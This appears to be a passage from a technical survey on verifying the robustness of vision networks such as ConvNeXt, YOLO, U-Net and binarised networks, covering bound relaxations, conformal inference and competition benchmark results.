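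Statistical methods scale to large networks because they only need to run the network on many inputs. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that tests until it can guarantee a probabilistic property, and reports results for networks on which the verifiers of the time were inconclusive. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, evaluates deterministic and probabilistic certificates separately because they give different guarantees. If 3,000 random images from the permitted box are all classified correctly, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the images in the box are misclassified. This holds for a network of any size, but an attacker needs only one misclassified image, and such images may make up far less than 0.1% of the box.

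## ConvNeXt and large-kernel networks: designs borrowed from transformers

The vision transformers that overtook convolutional networks after 2020 cut an image into square patches and repeatedly update each patch through attention, a weighted average over other patches, with weights the network computes from the image. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) asked how much of this success came from attention and how much from other design choices that arrived at the same time. They changed a ResNet one step at a time until it resembled Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, but never added attention. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, was slightly more accurate than Swin.

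Most of these changes leave a verifier's task the same or make it easier. Layer normalisation makes the task harder because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the image. Later networks use larger filters (also called kernels), up to 101 × 101. The convolution is still linear, but each output depends on far more inputs.

### From ResNet to ConvNeXt step by step

Liu and colleagues made the changes at two sizes, starting from ResNet-50 and ResNet-200. The table gives the top-1 accuracy on ImageNet after each change:

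| Change | From ResNet-50 | From ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.13% | 78.20% |
| New training recipe | 78.82% | 81.14% |
| Different number of blocks per stage | 79.36% | 81.33% |
| First layer cuts the image into patches | 79.51% | 81.59% |
| Depthwise convolutions | 78.28% | 80.54% |
| More channels | 80.50% | 81.85% |
| Inverted bottleneck | 80.64% | 82.64% |
| Depthwise convolution moved to the front | 79.92% | 82.04% |
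| 7 × 7 kernels | 80.57% | 82.30% |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 80.62% | 82.19% |
| One activation function per block | 81.27% | 82.71% |
| One normalisation per block | 81.41% | 83.17% |
| Layer instead of batch normalisation | 81.47% | 83.35% |
| Separate layers to shrink the grid | 81.97% | 83.60% |
| Swin transformer of the same size | 81.30% | 83.50% |

The new recipe trained for 300 passes over the data instead of 90 and distorted the training images more strongly. It accounts for 2.7 of the 5.8 points gained at the smaller size, with no change to the architecture. Much of the transformers' lead therefore probably came from better training.

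ResNet begins with a 7 × 7 convolution and its only max-pooling layer. Liu and colleagues replaced both with one 4 × 4 convolution that moves four pixels at a time. Switching to depthwise convolutions nearly halved the arithmetic but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Widening the first stage from 64 to 96 channels more than made up for the loss.

The inverted bottleneck expands the channels fourfold. Moving the depthwise convolution before the expansion means it processes a quarter as many channels, so a large kernel takes little computation. After this change, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 79.92% with 3 × 3 kernels to 80.35% with 5 × 5 and 80.57% with 7 × 7. Kernels of 9 × 9 and 11 × 11 gave no further gain.

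In the last change, Liu and colleagues placed 2 × 2 convolutions between the stages to shrink the grid. Training diverged until they added layer normalisation wherever the grid changes size.

### The finished block

A ConvNeXt block applies these operations in order:

1. a 7 × 7 depthwise convolution
2. layer normalisation over the channels at each position
3. a 1 × 1 convolution that expands the channels fourfold
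4. GELU
5. a 1 × 1 convolution that restores the original number of channels
6. a skip connection that adds the block's input

The block has four activations for each number that enters it, compared with 12 in MobileNetV2. The published layer sizes imply that ConvNeXt-T, the smaller of the two networks, has 29 million parameters and 8.6 million GELUs. ResNet-50 has slightly more activations, with 9.1 million ReLUs. ConvNeXt-T also has 23 layer normalisations, which together output about 3 million numbers.

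The two changes that most hinder verification had little effect on accuracy. Replacing ReLU with GELU gained 0.05 points at the smaller size, which is less than the variation between training runs, and lost 0.11 at the larger size. Replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation gained 0.06 points at the smaller size and 0.18 at the larger. A ConvNeXt with ReLU and batch normalisation would be piecewise linear, so branch and bound would be complete for it, and judging by these figures it would be almost as accurate. The main reason for doubt is the final change, which added half a point at the smaller size but needed extra normalisation to train at all. Batch normalisation might not have worked as well there.

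### Response normalisation in ConvNeXt V2

ConvNeXt V2, from 2023, adds global response normalisation after GELU. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, explain that it keeps a single inactive or dominant channel from stalling the network. For each channel c, the layer computes a strength g_c, the square root of the sum of the channel's squared values over all positions. It divides g_c by the mean strength of all channels to get n_c, and then turns each number x in the channel into

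x + γ_c·n_c·x + t_c,

where γ_c and t_c are learned constants. If two channels have strengths 3 and 1, the mean is 2, so n_c is 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

This layer causes the same two problems for a verifier as squeeze-and-excitation does. The Tiny version of V2 contains 8.6 million nonlinear products, almost four times as many as EfficientNet-B0, and a change to one pixel reaches the whole grid in the first block. In the original ConvNeXt block, only the depthwise convolution combines different positions, so the change spreads gradually.

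### Kernels from 7 × 7 to 101 × 101 and back

VGG-16 had established stacks of 3 × 3 convolutions as the standard, and ConvNeXt's 7 × 7 kernels led researchers to reconsider kernel size. *WBMM* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the designs that followed. RepLKNet (2022) used 31 × 31 kernels. SLaK (2023) reached 51 × 51 by building each kernel from sparse rectangular ones, and PeLK (2024) reached 101 × 101 by sharing weights within the kernel. UniRepLKNet (2024) used smaller 13 × 13 kernels, which its designers found to be a good compromise between accuracy and computation.

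The largest useful kernel on a grid of H × H positions is (2H − 1) × (2H − 1), because two positions are at most H − 1 steps apart in each direction. Any weights beyond that size are never applied to an input. ConvNeXt's four stages have grids of 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions per side, so the limits are 111, 55, 27 and 13. In the last stage, a 13 × 13 kernel therefore connects every position with every other.

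Speed is another reason to keep kernels small. To compute each output, a depthwise convolution with a k × k kernel reads from k separate rows of memory. In tests by Song and colleagues, enlarging kernels from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13 reduced speed by 71–78%, and enlarging them to 27 × 27 reduced it by 92–94%. GPU code written for RepLKNet and UniRepLKNet helps on small grids, but on a 224 × 224 grid it ran 13 × 13 kernels 89% slower than standard code ran 5 × 5 kernels.

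Song and colleagues instead propose cutting the grid into separate windows of 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 positions and multiplying each channel's values in a window by a matrix. As in a convolution, the weight between two positions depends only on the offset between them, so 13 · 13 = 169 weights fill the 49 × 49 matrix of a 7 × 7 window. Ordinary 3 × 3 depthwise convolutions between the blocks carry information from one window to the next. With 14 × 14 windows, the operation was faster than a 5 × 5 depthwise convolution, even though each output depends on 196 inputs instead of 25. Networks built this way trained 1.31 to 1.88 times as fast with comparable or higher accuracy.

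The matrix stays the same for every image after training, so a verifier can treat the operation as another linear layer. Swin's attention also multiplies the values in a window by a matrix, but it computes that matrix from the image, which makes the operation nonlinear.

### Convolutional networks and transformers today

In 2022, convolutional networks and transformers were about equally accurate for the same amount of computation. ConvNeXt-B reached 83.8% on ImageNet, and Swin-B, a transformer of similar size, reached 83.5%. Many people had expected pretraining on more data to favour transformers, but after pretraining on 14 million images, ConvNeXt-L reached 87.5% and Swin-L 87.3%. ConvNeXt was also up to 49% faster than Swin on an A100 GPU. Liu and colleagues thought that transformers might still suit some tasks better, such as those that combine images with other kinds of data.

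These comparisons are almost five years old, and more recent evidence is patchy. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (Liang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes convolutional networks in passing as still a dominant choice for generating images and video. Hybrids of convolutional networks and transformers, such as the most accurate MobileNetV4 models, are also competitive. Pure convolutional networks are still in use and matched transformers at moderate sizes, but this evidence doesn't show how they compare with the largest current transformers.

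### Merged branches and large kernels in a verifier

RepLKNet trains a small kernel alongside each large one and adds their outputs. After training, it merges the two, a step called structural reparameterisation. Each branch first absorbs its batch normalisation. The small kernel then gets a border of zeros and is added to the large one. In one dimension, let the large kernel be (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and the small one (0.1, −0.4, 0.1). Their sum is

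(0.1, 0.2 + 0.1, 0.5 − 0.4, 0.2 + 0.1, 0.1) = (0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1).

The merged layer computes the same function apart from rounding, but it gives tighter interval bounds. If every input can change by up to ε, the interval method gives a half-width of 1.1ε for the large branch and 0.6ε for the small one, or 1.7ε in total. For the merged kernel it gives 0.9ε, which is exact. Merging does not change backward linear bounds, because they add the two sets of coefficients anyway.

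A single large kernel adds no approximation error either, but it increases the amount of data a verifier must carry. Take a neuron in the middle of the grid after the third block of ConvNeXt's first stage. To express its bounds in terms of the first layer's output, the verifier needs a coefficient for every number there that can influence it:

| Kernel | Positions that matter | Coefficients per bound |
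|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 7 × 7 | 4,704 |
| 7 × 7 | 19 × 19 | 34,656 |
| 13 × 13 | 37 × 37 | 131,424 |
| 31 × 31 or larger | 56 × 56 (all) | 301,056 |

With 31 × 31 kernels, the verifier needs as many coefficients as it would for a fully connected network, and it can no longer save memory by storing only the nonzero ones. Running time probably increases too, because each backward step applies the same kernel in reverse and so must collect values from as many rows.

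Large kernels also reduce the benefit of limiting changes to a few pixels. Changing a single pixel affects one of the 3,136 positions in the output of ConvNeXt's first layer. A 7 × 7 convolution then spreads the change to 49 positions, while a 31 × 31 convolution would spread it to 961.

How much a large kernel widens interval bounds depends on its weights. Under the random-weight estimate used for VGG-16, a depthwise layer widens intervals in proportion to the side of its kernel, so a 31 × 31 kernel widens them about ten times as much as a 3 × 3 kernel. Trained kernels are more regular than random ones. Earlier work had sorted millions of depthwise kernels from trained networks, mainly ConvNeXts, into a few classes and reduced these to eight typical filters. Lindeberg and colleagues modelled the eight with simple smoothing and difference filters. A reduced ConvNeXt V2 that used only these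 modelled filters was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one with freely learned filters. A smoothing filter of any size does not widen intervals if its weights are positive and add up to 1, so the random-weight estimate may be too pessimistic for large kernels.

### Why layer normalisation has no useful Lipschitz constant

At each position, layer normalisation takes the values x₁ to x_C of the C channels and computes

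y_i = γ_i(x_i − μ)/√(σ² + δ) + t_i,

where μ is the mean of the C values, σ² is their variance and δ is a tiny constant. Unlike batch normalisation, which uses a stored mean and variance after training, layer normalisation computes both afresh for every position of every image. Subtracting the mean is still linear, but dividing by the standard deviation is not.

Two channels are enough to show how badly the division can behave. Call their values a and b, and leave out γ, t and δ. The mean is (a + b)/2, so the first channel differs from it by (a − b)/2, and the standard deviation is |a − b|/2. The first output is therefore

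(a − b)/|a − b|,

which is 1 if a is larger and −1 if b is larger. With b = 0, moving a from −0.001 to 0.001 changes the output from −1 to 1. The same jump occurs however close the two values of a are, so the function has no finite Lipschitz constant.

The constant δ removes the jump but leaves a very steep slope. Without γ, layer normalisation has a Lipschitz constant of 1/√δ in Euclidean distance, whatever the number of channels. For δ = 10⁻⁶, a common choice, this is 1,000 for a single layer. Networks with a built-in limit on their Lipschitz constant therefore cannot use standard layer normalisation.

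A proof of local robustness needs much less, because it covers only the images near one photograph. If σ is at least 0.5 for all of them, the layer stretches distances at most twofold. For σ to come close to zero, all 96 or more channels at a position would have to take nearly the same value, which seems unlikely within a small ε, but the verifier has to prove that it doesn't happen. If its intervals for all the channels at a position have a value in common, it cannot exclude σ = 0, and the upper bound on 1/√(σ² + δ) is then 1,000. Normalised values cannot exceed √(C − 1) in size before the layer applies γ and t, but for 96 channels this still allows a range of ±9.7, which is far too wide to be useful.

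### Relaxations for layer normalisation

Even when σ stays well away from zero, a verifier must track how the numerator and denominator vary together. Suppose a lies in [2.9, 3.1] and b in [0.9, 1.1]. Then a's difference from the mean, d = (a − b)/2, lies in [0.9, 1.1]. The standard deviation σ equals d, so the true output is always 1. The interval method treats d and σ as unrelated, so it gives a range of [0.9/1.1, 1.1/0.9], or about [0.82, 1.22].

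Linear bounds recover most of the connection. The function 1/σ is convex for positive σ, so its chord and its tangent at σ = 1 enclose it:

2 − σ ≤ 1/σ ≤ (2 − σ)/0.99.

McCormick's inequalities then bound the product of d and 1/σ. Averaging their two upper bounds cancels the terms in d and gives d/σ ≤ 1.02. One of the two lower bounds gives d/σ ≥ 0.99. This narrows the range from [0.82, 1.22] to [0.99, 1.02].

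With more channels, σ is no longer a linear function of the inputs, so the verifier must also bound the squares, which are convex, and the square root, which is concave. Chords and tangents can bound both, but each bound adds some error. GenBaB handles products and divisions of this kind in small transformers.

The other published remedies change the network. Some researchers have trained transformers whose layer normalisation subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, which makes the operation linear. Others have replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation.

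### The vision transformer benchmark

The competition's vision transformer benchmark uses the second of these routes and is the nearest evidence from the competition for designs of this kind. The developers of α,β-CROWN trained two small transformers on CIFAR-10 and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation to make verification feasible. One has two layers and cuts each image into four patches, and the other has three layers and 16 patches. They have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and classify about 60% of test images correctly. The larger transformers in the ImageNet comparisons have more than a thousand times as many parameters.

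The benchmark asks for local robustness at ε = 1/255, with 100 images per network and 100 seconds per image. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues recorded these results:

| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 125 of 200 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 83 of 200 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 67 of 200 | 0 |

An attack with 1,000 restarts had failed on all 75 images that α,β-CROWN did not resolve, because the selection excludes known counterexamples. All 75 would count as robust under the attack alone, but none count toward certified accuracy. In 2026 the benchmark moved from the extended to the regular track, where Ladner and colleagues list it with the same number of networks and images.

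Verification tools do better, even on much larger networks, when there are few inputs. In the 2025 benchmark cGAN, one network generates a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters, and some contain a vision transformer. But only five inputs vary (the distance and four random numbers), and three tools settled all 21 properties.

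Neither competition report lists a ConvNeXt among its networks, and the transformer results only partly apply to it. ConvNeXt has no attention, so a verifier avoids the products of activations and the exponentials that attention involves. But ConvNeXt-T has about 400 times as many parameters as the benchmark's transformers and 49 times as many inputs, and it keeps its layer normalisation.

Liu and colleagues tested ConvNeXt's robustness on images with added noise, blur and similar damage. ConvNeXt-T had a corruption error of 53.2, compared with 76.7 for ResNet-50 (lower is better). Part of this difference may come from ConvNeXt's newer training recipe, since the ResNet-50 was trained with an older one. The tests use a fixed collection of damaged images, so they do not prove local robustness.

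## YOLO and U-Net: networks with many outputs

Most of the networks discussed so far assign one class to a whole image. A detector such as YOLO draws a box around each object in an image, and a segmentation network such as U-Net assigns a class to every pixel. Both consist mainly of convolutions, simple activation functions and pooling, which verifiers can already bound. New difficulties arise because the output can contain tens of thousands of numbers and because it is less obvious what a correct answer is.

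### How YOLO turns an image into boxes

YOLO stands for "you only look once", because the network predicts all its boxes in a single pass. In YOLOv2, which Joseph Redmon and Ali Farhadi published in 2016, convolutions and pooling reduce an image of 416 × 416 pixels to a grid of 13 × 13 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels. For every cell, the network predicts five boxes with 25 numbers each: four for position and size, one for the confidence that the box contains an object (objectness), and 20 class scores. The full output is 845 boxes, or 21,125 numbers.

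The four position numbers are corrections to a default box. If the cell is in column c_x, counted from 0, and the default box is p_w cells wide, the box has

centre b_x = c_x + σ(t_x) and width b_w = p_w · e^(t_w),

where t_x and t_w are raw outputs and σ is the sigmoid. The vertical position and height work the same way. With c_x = 6, t_x = 0, p_w = 3 and t_w = 0.2, the centre is 6.5 cells, or 208 pixels, from the left edge, and the box is about 117 pixels wide.

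A short program then turns the 845 boxes into a list of objects. It multiplies each box's objectness by its highest class probability, discards boxes whose score is below a threshold, and removes duplicates.

Later versions changed most of these steps. YOLOv3 (2018) makes predictions on three grids at different resolutions, which helps with small objects. YOLOX (2021) and YOLOv8 (2023) dropped the default boxes and predict positions and classes in separate branches. YOLOv8 also has no objectness score, uses SiLU activations, and computes the distance to each edge of a box as a weighted average of 16 possible distances. It predicts 8,400 boxes for a 640 × 640 pixel image. YOLOv10 (2024) learns to predict a single box for each object, so it does not need to remove duplicates, and YOLOv12 (2025) adds attention. SiLU, the weighted averages and attention all make verification harder, but skipping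 duplicate removal makes the property easier to state.

### How U-Net labels every pixel

Olaf Ronneberger, Philipp Fischer and Thomas Brox introduced U-Net in 2015 to outline cells in microscope images. Its first half, the encoder, resembles VGG-16. The encoder applies two 3 × 3 convolutions with ReLUs, halves the grid with max pooling, doubles the number of channels, and repeats these steps until the grid is 28 × 28 with 1,024 channels. Each position then depends on a large part of the image, but most of the detail about exact locations is gone.

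The decoder enlarges the grid again in four steps. Each step begins with a transposed convolution, which spreads every number over a 2 × 2 patch using learned weights. The network then adds the encoder's output of matching resolution as extra channels, which brings back the lost detail, and applies two 3 × 3 convolutions. A final 1 × 1 convolution gives each pixel one score per class, and the pixel's label is the class with the highest score. The original network takes an image of 572 × 572 pixels and labels the central 388 × 388, or 150,544 pixels.

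Transposed convolution and concatenation are both linear, so the original U-Net is piecewise linear and branch and bound is complete for it. However, its size makes it hard to verify. Based on the published layer sizes, it has about 31 million parameters, fewer than a quarter of VGG-16's, but about 115 million ReLUs, more than eight times as many as VGG-16. It has so many ReLUs because it keeps 64 channels at nearly full resolution at both ends. A verifier that works backwards must also store the coefficients for each copied array until it reaches the matching encoder layer.

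Verification takes more work when a network has more outputs. Checking a CIFAR-10 classifier's robustness on one image requires nine bounds, one for each wrong class. A U-Net with two classes requires 150,544 bounds, one per pixel. Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes with 19 classes and about two million pixels per image, requires nearly 38 million.

### Confidence thresholds and box overlap

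Unlike a classifier's property, which only compares scores with one another, a detector's property compares a score with a fixed threshold. If the threshold applies to objectness alone, the verifier can avoid the sigmoid by using a linear condition on the raw output t. For a threshold of 0.6, σ(t) > 0.6 exactly when t > ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If the threshold applies to objectness multiplied by class probability, the verifier has to bound a sigmoid, a softmax and a product.

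*ROSAR* (2024), a study of detectors for sonar images, states such a property for a single YOLOX box. An input violates it if the box's objectness falls below the threshold or its predicted class changes. The property doesn't cover the box's position, so the box could move off the object without violating it.

The usual measure of position is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Suppose the reference box is 10 × 10, and the predicted box has the same left, top and bottom edges but its right edge lies anywhere between 8 and 12. The IoU is 0.8 when the right edge is at 8, 1 at 10 and 0.83 at 12, so it never falls below 0.8.

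The bounds are much looser if the verifier passes intervals through the formula one operation at a time. The shared area lies in [80, 100] and the predicted box's area in [80, 120]. The total area is the sum of both boxes' areas minus the shared area, so it lies in [80, 140]. Dividing gives an IoU between 80/140 and 100/80, or [0.57, 1.25]. The upper bound is impossible, and the lower bound is too weak to prove that the IoU stays above 0.7. The calculation treats the shared area and the total area as unrelated, although both depend on the same edge.

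*VerifIoU* (2024) compares this step-by-step method with one that bounds the IoU function as a whole, and finds the second better overall on a detector that locates runways. Bounding the whole function is practical because, with three edges fixed, the IoU rises as the fourth edge approaches its reference position and falls after the edge passes it. The smallest value therefore lies at an end of each edge's range, so a verifier needs to check only the 16 combinations of these ends. The method assumes one box per image, and *VerifIoU* leaves YOLO and the removal of duplicates to future work.

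### Removing duplicate boxes

Several cells often predict a box for the same object. The standard remedy, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats with the remaining boxes.

A tiny change in the scores can abruptly change the result. Suppose three boxes A, B and C of equal size lie in a row, each shifted by a quarter of its width from the one before. Neighbouring boxes have an IoU of 0.6, while A and C have an IoU of 0.33. Suppose also that the IoU limit is 0.5 and the scores are 0.81, 0.80 and 0.70. The program keeps A, deletes B and keeps C, so it reports two objects. If A's score drops to 0.79, the program keeps B and deletes A and C, so it reports one object.

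A verifier that included non-maximum suppression would have to consider every order of the scores that the input set allows and every pair of boxes whose IoU might cross the threshold. Verifying a property of the network's raw outputs instead avoids this, but then the proof does not cover the final list of objects.

### "Or" conditions and shares of pixels

A verifier can prove that a classifier is robust by checking the wrong classes one at a time, because the correct class must score higher than each of them. A detector, however, succeeds if at least one box finds the object, and that box can differ between permitted images. A counterexample is therefore a permitted image in which every box misses the object.

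Suppose two boxes could detect an object, and their confidences exceed the threshold by m₁ = x and m₂ = 0.2 − x, with x in [−1, 1]. Each box misses the object for some x, so a verifier that examines them separately can't prove that the object is always detected. But m₁ + m₂ is always 0.2, so at least one of them is always positive. A verifier can prove this with linear bounds because x cancels in the sum. With hundreds of boxes, it has to find suitable weights for the sum or split the input set into cases in which a single box is enough.

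For segmentation, requiring every pixel to keep its label is usually too strict, since a few pixels on the edge of an object may change harmlessly. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts the pixels into three groups. A pixel is robust if it keeps its label for every permitted image, non-robust if it loses its label for every permitted image, and unknown otherwise. The robustness value of an image is the percentage of its pixels that are robust. If the permitted set includes the original image, no pixel can be non-robust, because every pixel keeps its label in the original.

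The unknown group also contains pixels that are robust but whose bounds are too loose. The method of Hashemi and colleagues counts a pixel as robust only if the lower bound of its original class is above the upper bounds of all the others. If the original class scores between 2 and 4 and another class between 1 and 3, the pixel is unknown, even if the original class always scores exactly 1 higher. Bounding the difference between the scores, as verifiers do for classifiers, would show that this pixel is robust.

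### The YOLO benchmark

The developers of α,β-CROWN built the competition's YOLO benchmark from a simplified YOLOv2. They replaced most of the network with a much smaller one that takes images of 52 × 52 pixels, or 8,112 input values, but kept the full output of 845 boxes. They also trained it on adversarial examples. For every permitted image, the property requires at least one box to predict the original object with a confidence above the threshold, which is an "or" condition on the raw outputs. There is no mention of a minimum IoU or the removal of duplicates in the benchmark's description.

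The 72 instances have an average time limit of five minutes. Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues give these results for 2025 and 2026:

| Tool | Proved in 2025 | Proved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 61 | 66 |
| Vibecheck | not entered | 64 |
| NeuralSAT | 52 | 64 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 50 |
| SuperSimple | not entered | 8 |
| NNV | 71 | no result |

No tool found a counterexample in either year. SuperSimple never branches, but it also ran without a GPU, so the gap between 8 and 66 proofs may overstate the effect of branching. Branching probably still accounts for most of the gap.

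The results show that verifiers can handle "or" conditions over hundreds of boxes, but they are much weaker evidence that this extends to detectors in use. A 640 × 640 image has 151 times as many input values as the benchmark's images, and current YOLO networks are far larger than the benchmark's and no longer piecewise linear. *ROSAR* describes formal verification of YOLOX as infeasible in most cases with limited resources, and instead measures how often attacks succeed.

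Another detection benchmark, CCTSDB-YOLO, varies only two inputs. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT settled all 39 instances in 2025, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for 28. As with VGG-16 and the road-scene generators, having few free inputs makes verification much easier.

### The Collins Aerospace benchmark

The Collins Aerospace benchmark has the largest input in the competition, at about 1.2 million values. This is consistent with a 640 × 640-pixel colour image, a common size for detectors, but neither competition report describes the task. The network has 1.8 million parameters, skip connections, max pooling, squared activations and leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to 0.

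There are six instances, with an average time limit of one hour. The perfect scores in the 2025 and 2026 tables consist entirely of counterexamples, with no proofs. In 2025, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT found counterexamples for all six instances. In 2026, four tools found all six, and NNV found two.

At this scale, finding a counterexample is much easier than finding a proof. An attack only has to run the network and compute its gradients many times, whereas a proof requires bounds on every hidden neuron. All six properties are false, so no sound tool could have proved them, and the benchmark provides no evidence about whether a proof with 1.2 million inputs is possible.

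### Conformal inference

Conformal inference is another statistical method for networks too large for bound propagation. It draws random images from the input set, runs the network on each, and scores each output, for example by its distance from the usual value. It then derives a limit that the score for another random image will probably not exceed.

Suppose there are 99 runs and the limit is the 95th smallest score. The score of a new image is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, so the chance that it stays within the limit is at least 95%. In general, with m runs and an accepted failure rate η, the limit is the score with rank

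ℓ = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − η)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The 95% is an average over all possible samples, and an unlucky sample gives a limit that is too low. Hashemi and colleagues therefore state two probabilities, the share of the input distribution that the limit covers and the confidence in that coverage. If the limit is the largest of m scores, it covers less than 99.9% of the distribution with probability 0.999^m, so 6,905 runs give 99.9% confidence. Using the second-largest score instead requires 9,230 runs.

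This method is hard to apply to segmentation because there are so many outputs. If each pixel has a separate guarantee of 99.9%, the failure probabilities add up, and the combined guarantee for 1,000 pixels is zero. Using one score for the whole output avoids this problem. But the simplest version encloses all the class scores in a box that ignores how they are related, and Hashemi and colleagues found that such boxes become too loose as the number of outputs grows.

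An earlier method by the same group trains a small ReLU network g to imitate the large network f. A verifier computes a sound set that contains every output of g. Conformal inference then bounds the error f − g, and the method enlarges the set by that amount. This gives a tighter result because the errors are usually much smaller than the outputs themselves. It fails when many pixels vary, because g becomes difficult to train and the verifier runs out of memory. In the newer method, g is f with an added block that confines its outputs to the convex hull of a sample, the smallest convex set that contains all the sampled outputs. This needs no training and allows every pixel to vary. Hashemi and colleagues tested it on street scenes, eye scans and chest X-rays, and report much tighter guarantees than earlier methods gave. (Randomised smoothing, the main alternative, certifies a version of the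 network that averages over random noise.)

NNV3, which Tumlin and colleagues described in September 2026, offers conformal inference alongside its sound star-set methods. They propose conformal inference for large segmentation networks and cite earlier results on lung X-rays. Their own test covers three of the 72 YOLO properties, at ε = 1/255. With 9,230 runs per property and both probabilities at 99.9%, NNV3 returned "unsat" for all three in about two minutes each. Unlike an "unsat" from α,β-CROWN, this result is not a proof, because the computed set may leave out some of the network's outputs.

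### Random images and worst-case images

Like other statistical guarantees, this one covers random images and not the ones an attacker would choose. The difference is large when there are many inputs. Take a score that is simply the sum of the benchmark's 8,112 input values, each of which may change by up to ε. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the sum by 8,112ε. If the changes are independent and uniformly random, the sum has a standard deviation of

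ε · √(8,112/3) = 52ε,

and 99.9% of random images raise it by less than about 161ε. A conformal limit near 161ε would be correct as a statement about random images, but fifty times too small for the worst case.

Adversarial examples exist in trained networks for a similar reason, although these networks are not simple sums. Many small changes all push the score in the same direction. A conformal guarantee therefore suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, if the sampled distribution resembles the real one, but it cannot replace a proof of local robustness.

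### NNV's disputed scores

The difference between these guarantees affects how to interpret NNV's 2025 results. The organisers credited NNV with 71 YOLO proofs, ten more than α,β-CROWN, and with proving 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties, compared with 100 for α,β-CROWN.

The CIFAR-100 figure conflicts with the result for α,β-CROWN, which received credit for 29 counterexamples on the same 200 properties. Since 190 + 29 is 219, at least 19 properties must have received both a proof and a counterexample, which cannot both be right. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition under two rules to deal with rounding. The first accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly on the organisers' machine, and NNV came first on CIFAR-100 with 1,900 points. The second allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Under this rule, exactly 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong, which left 171 proofs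 and a score of −1,140, the lowest on the benchmark.

The YOLO score stayed at 71 under both rules, but this is weak evidence that the score is correct. The organisers can penalise a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample, and no tool found one on YOLO.

The published evidence does not show whether conformal inference, which can miss rare counterexamples, caused NNV's false proofs. NNV's developers told the organisers that the tool had star-set and conformal modes and that they chose a method for each benchmark, but did not say which they used where. They plausibly used the conformal mode for YOLO, since Tumlin and colleagues later used it on that benchmark. However, NNV proved nothing on TinyImageNet or VGG-16 in 2025, although sampling would have been possible there too. A programming error in a star-set method could also produce false proofs.

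Sampling can fail badly without a statistical guarantee. Another entry, SobolBox from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, estimates a network's output range from sampled points and a local search, and its developer describes its "unsat" answers as unsound. On the benchmark of sentence classifiers, 382 of its 795 credited proofs became wrong answers under the second rule.

For YOLO, the 61 proofs by α,β-CROWN are therefore a safer figure for 2025 than NNV's 71. In 2026, however, NNV proved 93 properties on CIFAR-100 and 80 on TinyImageNet without a penalty on either. It does not appear in that year's YOLO results, but the organisers omit any tool that timed out on every instance.

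## Binarised and low-precision networks

Most of the networks described so far store each weight and activation as a 32-bit floating-point number. A quantised network uses fewer bits, often eight. A binarised network restricts most weights and activations to two values, +1 and −1. Binarisation saves memory and energy on small devices, and it lets a verifier use logic instead of linear bounds. Most verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, but the program that runs a network rounds its results. This mismatch affects all networks, and low precision makes it more noticeable.

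### Convolution with one-bit numbers

XNOR-Net, which Mohammad Rastegari and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces multiplications of +1s and −1s with a logical operation. The product of two such numbers is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so if a computer stores +1 as the bit 1 and −1 as the bit 0, multiplying them is the same as applying XNOR. When p of n pairs agree, the products add up to p − (n − p) = 2p − n. A processor can therefore compare 64 pairs at once and count the agreements instead of doing 64 multiplications and additions. XNOR-Net then multiplies each filter's result by one real number to restore its scale.

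The activation function is sign(x), which is 1 for x ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. In a trained network, batch normalisation followed by the sign function compares the input with a threshold. For example, if the normalisation turns a sum z into 0.5(z − 3) + 1, the sign function outputs 1 exactly when z ≥ 1.

With one bit per weight, VGG-16 would shrink from 553 MB to 17 MB. But binarisation lowers accuracy. XNOR-Net's version of ResNet-18 had a top-1 accuracy of 51.2% on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for the original. Later designs regained much of the loss, partly by reintroducing real-valued numbers. Bi-Real Net (2018) added skip connections that carry the real-valued sums past the sign function. ReActNet (2020), which also learns the threshold of each channel's sign function, reached 69.4%.

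### Why linear bounds on the sign function are loose

Suppose a neuron's input lies in [−0.01, 0.01]. For a ReLU, the triangle relaxation is off by at most 0.005, and the error shrinks with the interval. The sign function jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so any convex shape that encloses its graph contains every value from −1 to 1 there. This gap stays at 2 however narrow the interval is, as long as the interval contains zero.

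The available linear bounds are also poor. One upper bound is the constant 1, which does not depend on the input. The other rises from −1 at the left end of the interval to 1 at zero, a slope of 200, and reaches 3 at the right end. Back-substitution through this line multiplies every earlier error by 200.

Splitting at zero removes the error, because the function is constant on each side. Branch and bound therefore still works in principle, but each unstable neuron contributes its full error until the verifier splits it.

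### A binary neuron as a counting constraint

If all the activations are bits, a verifier can avoid relaxations by writing the network as a Boolean formula. It then passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) is an early example of this approach.

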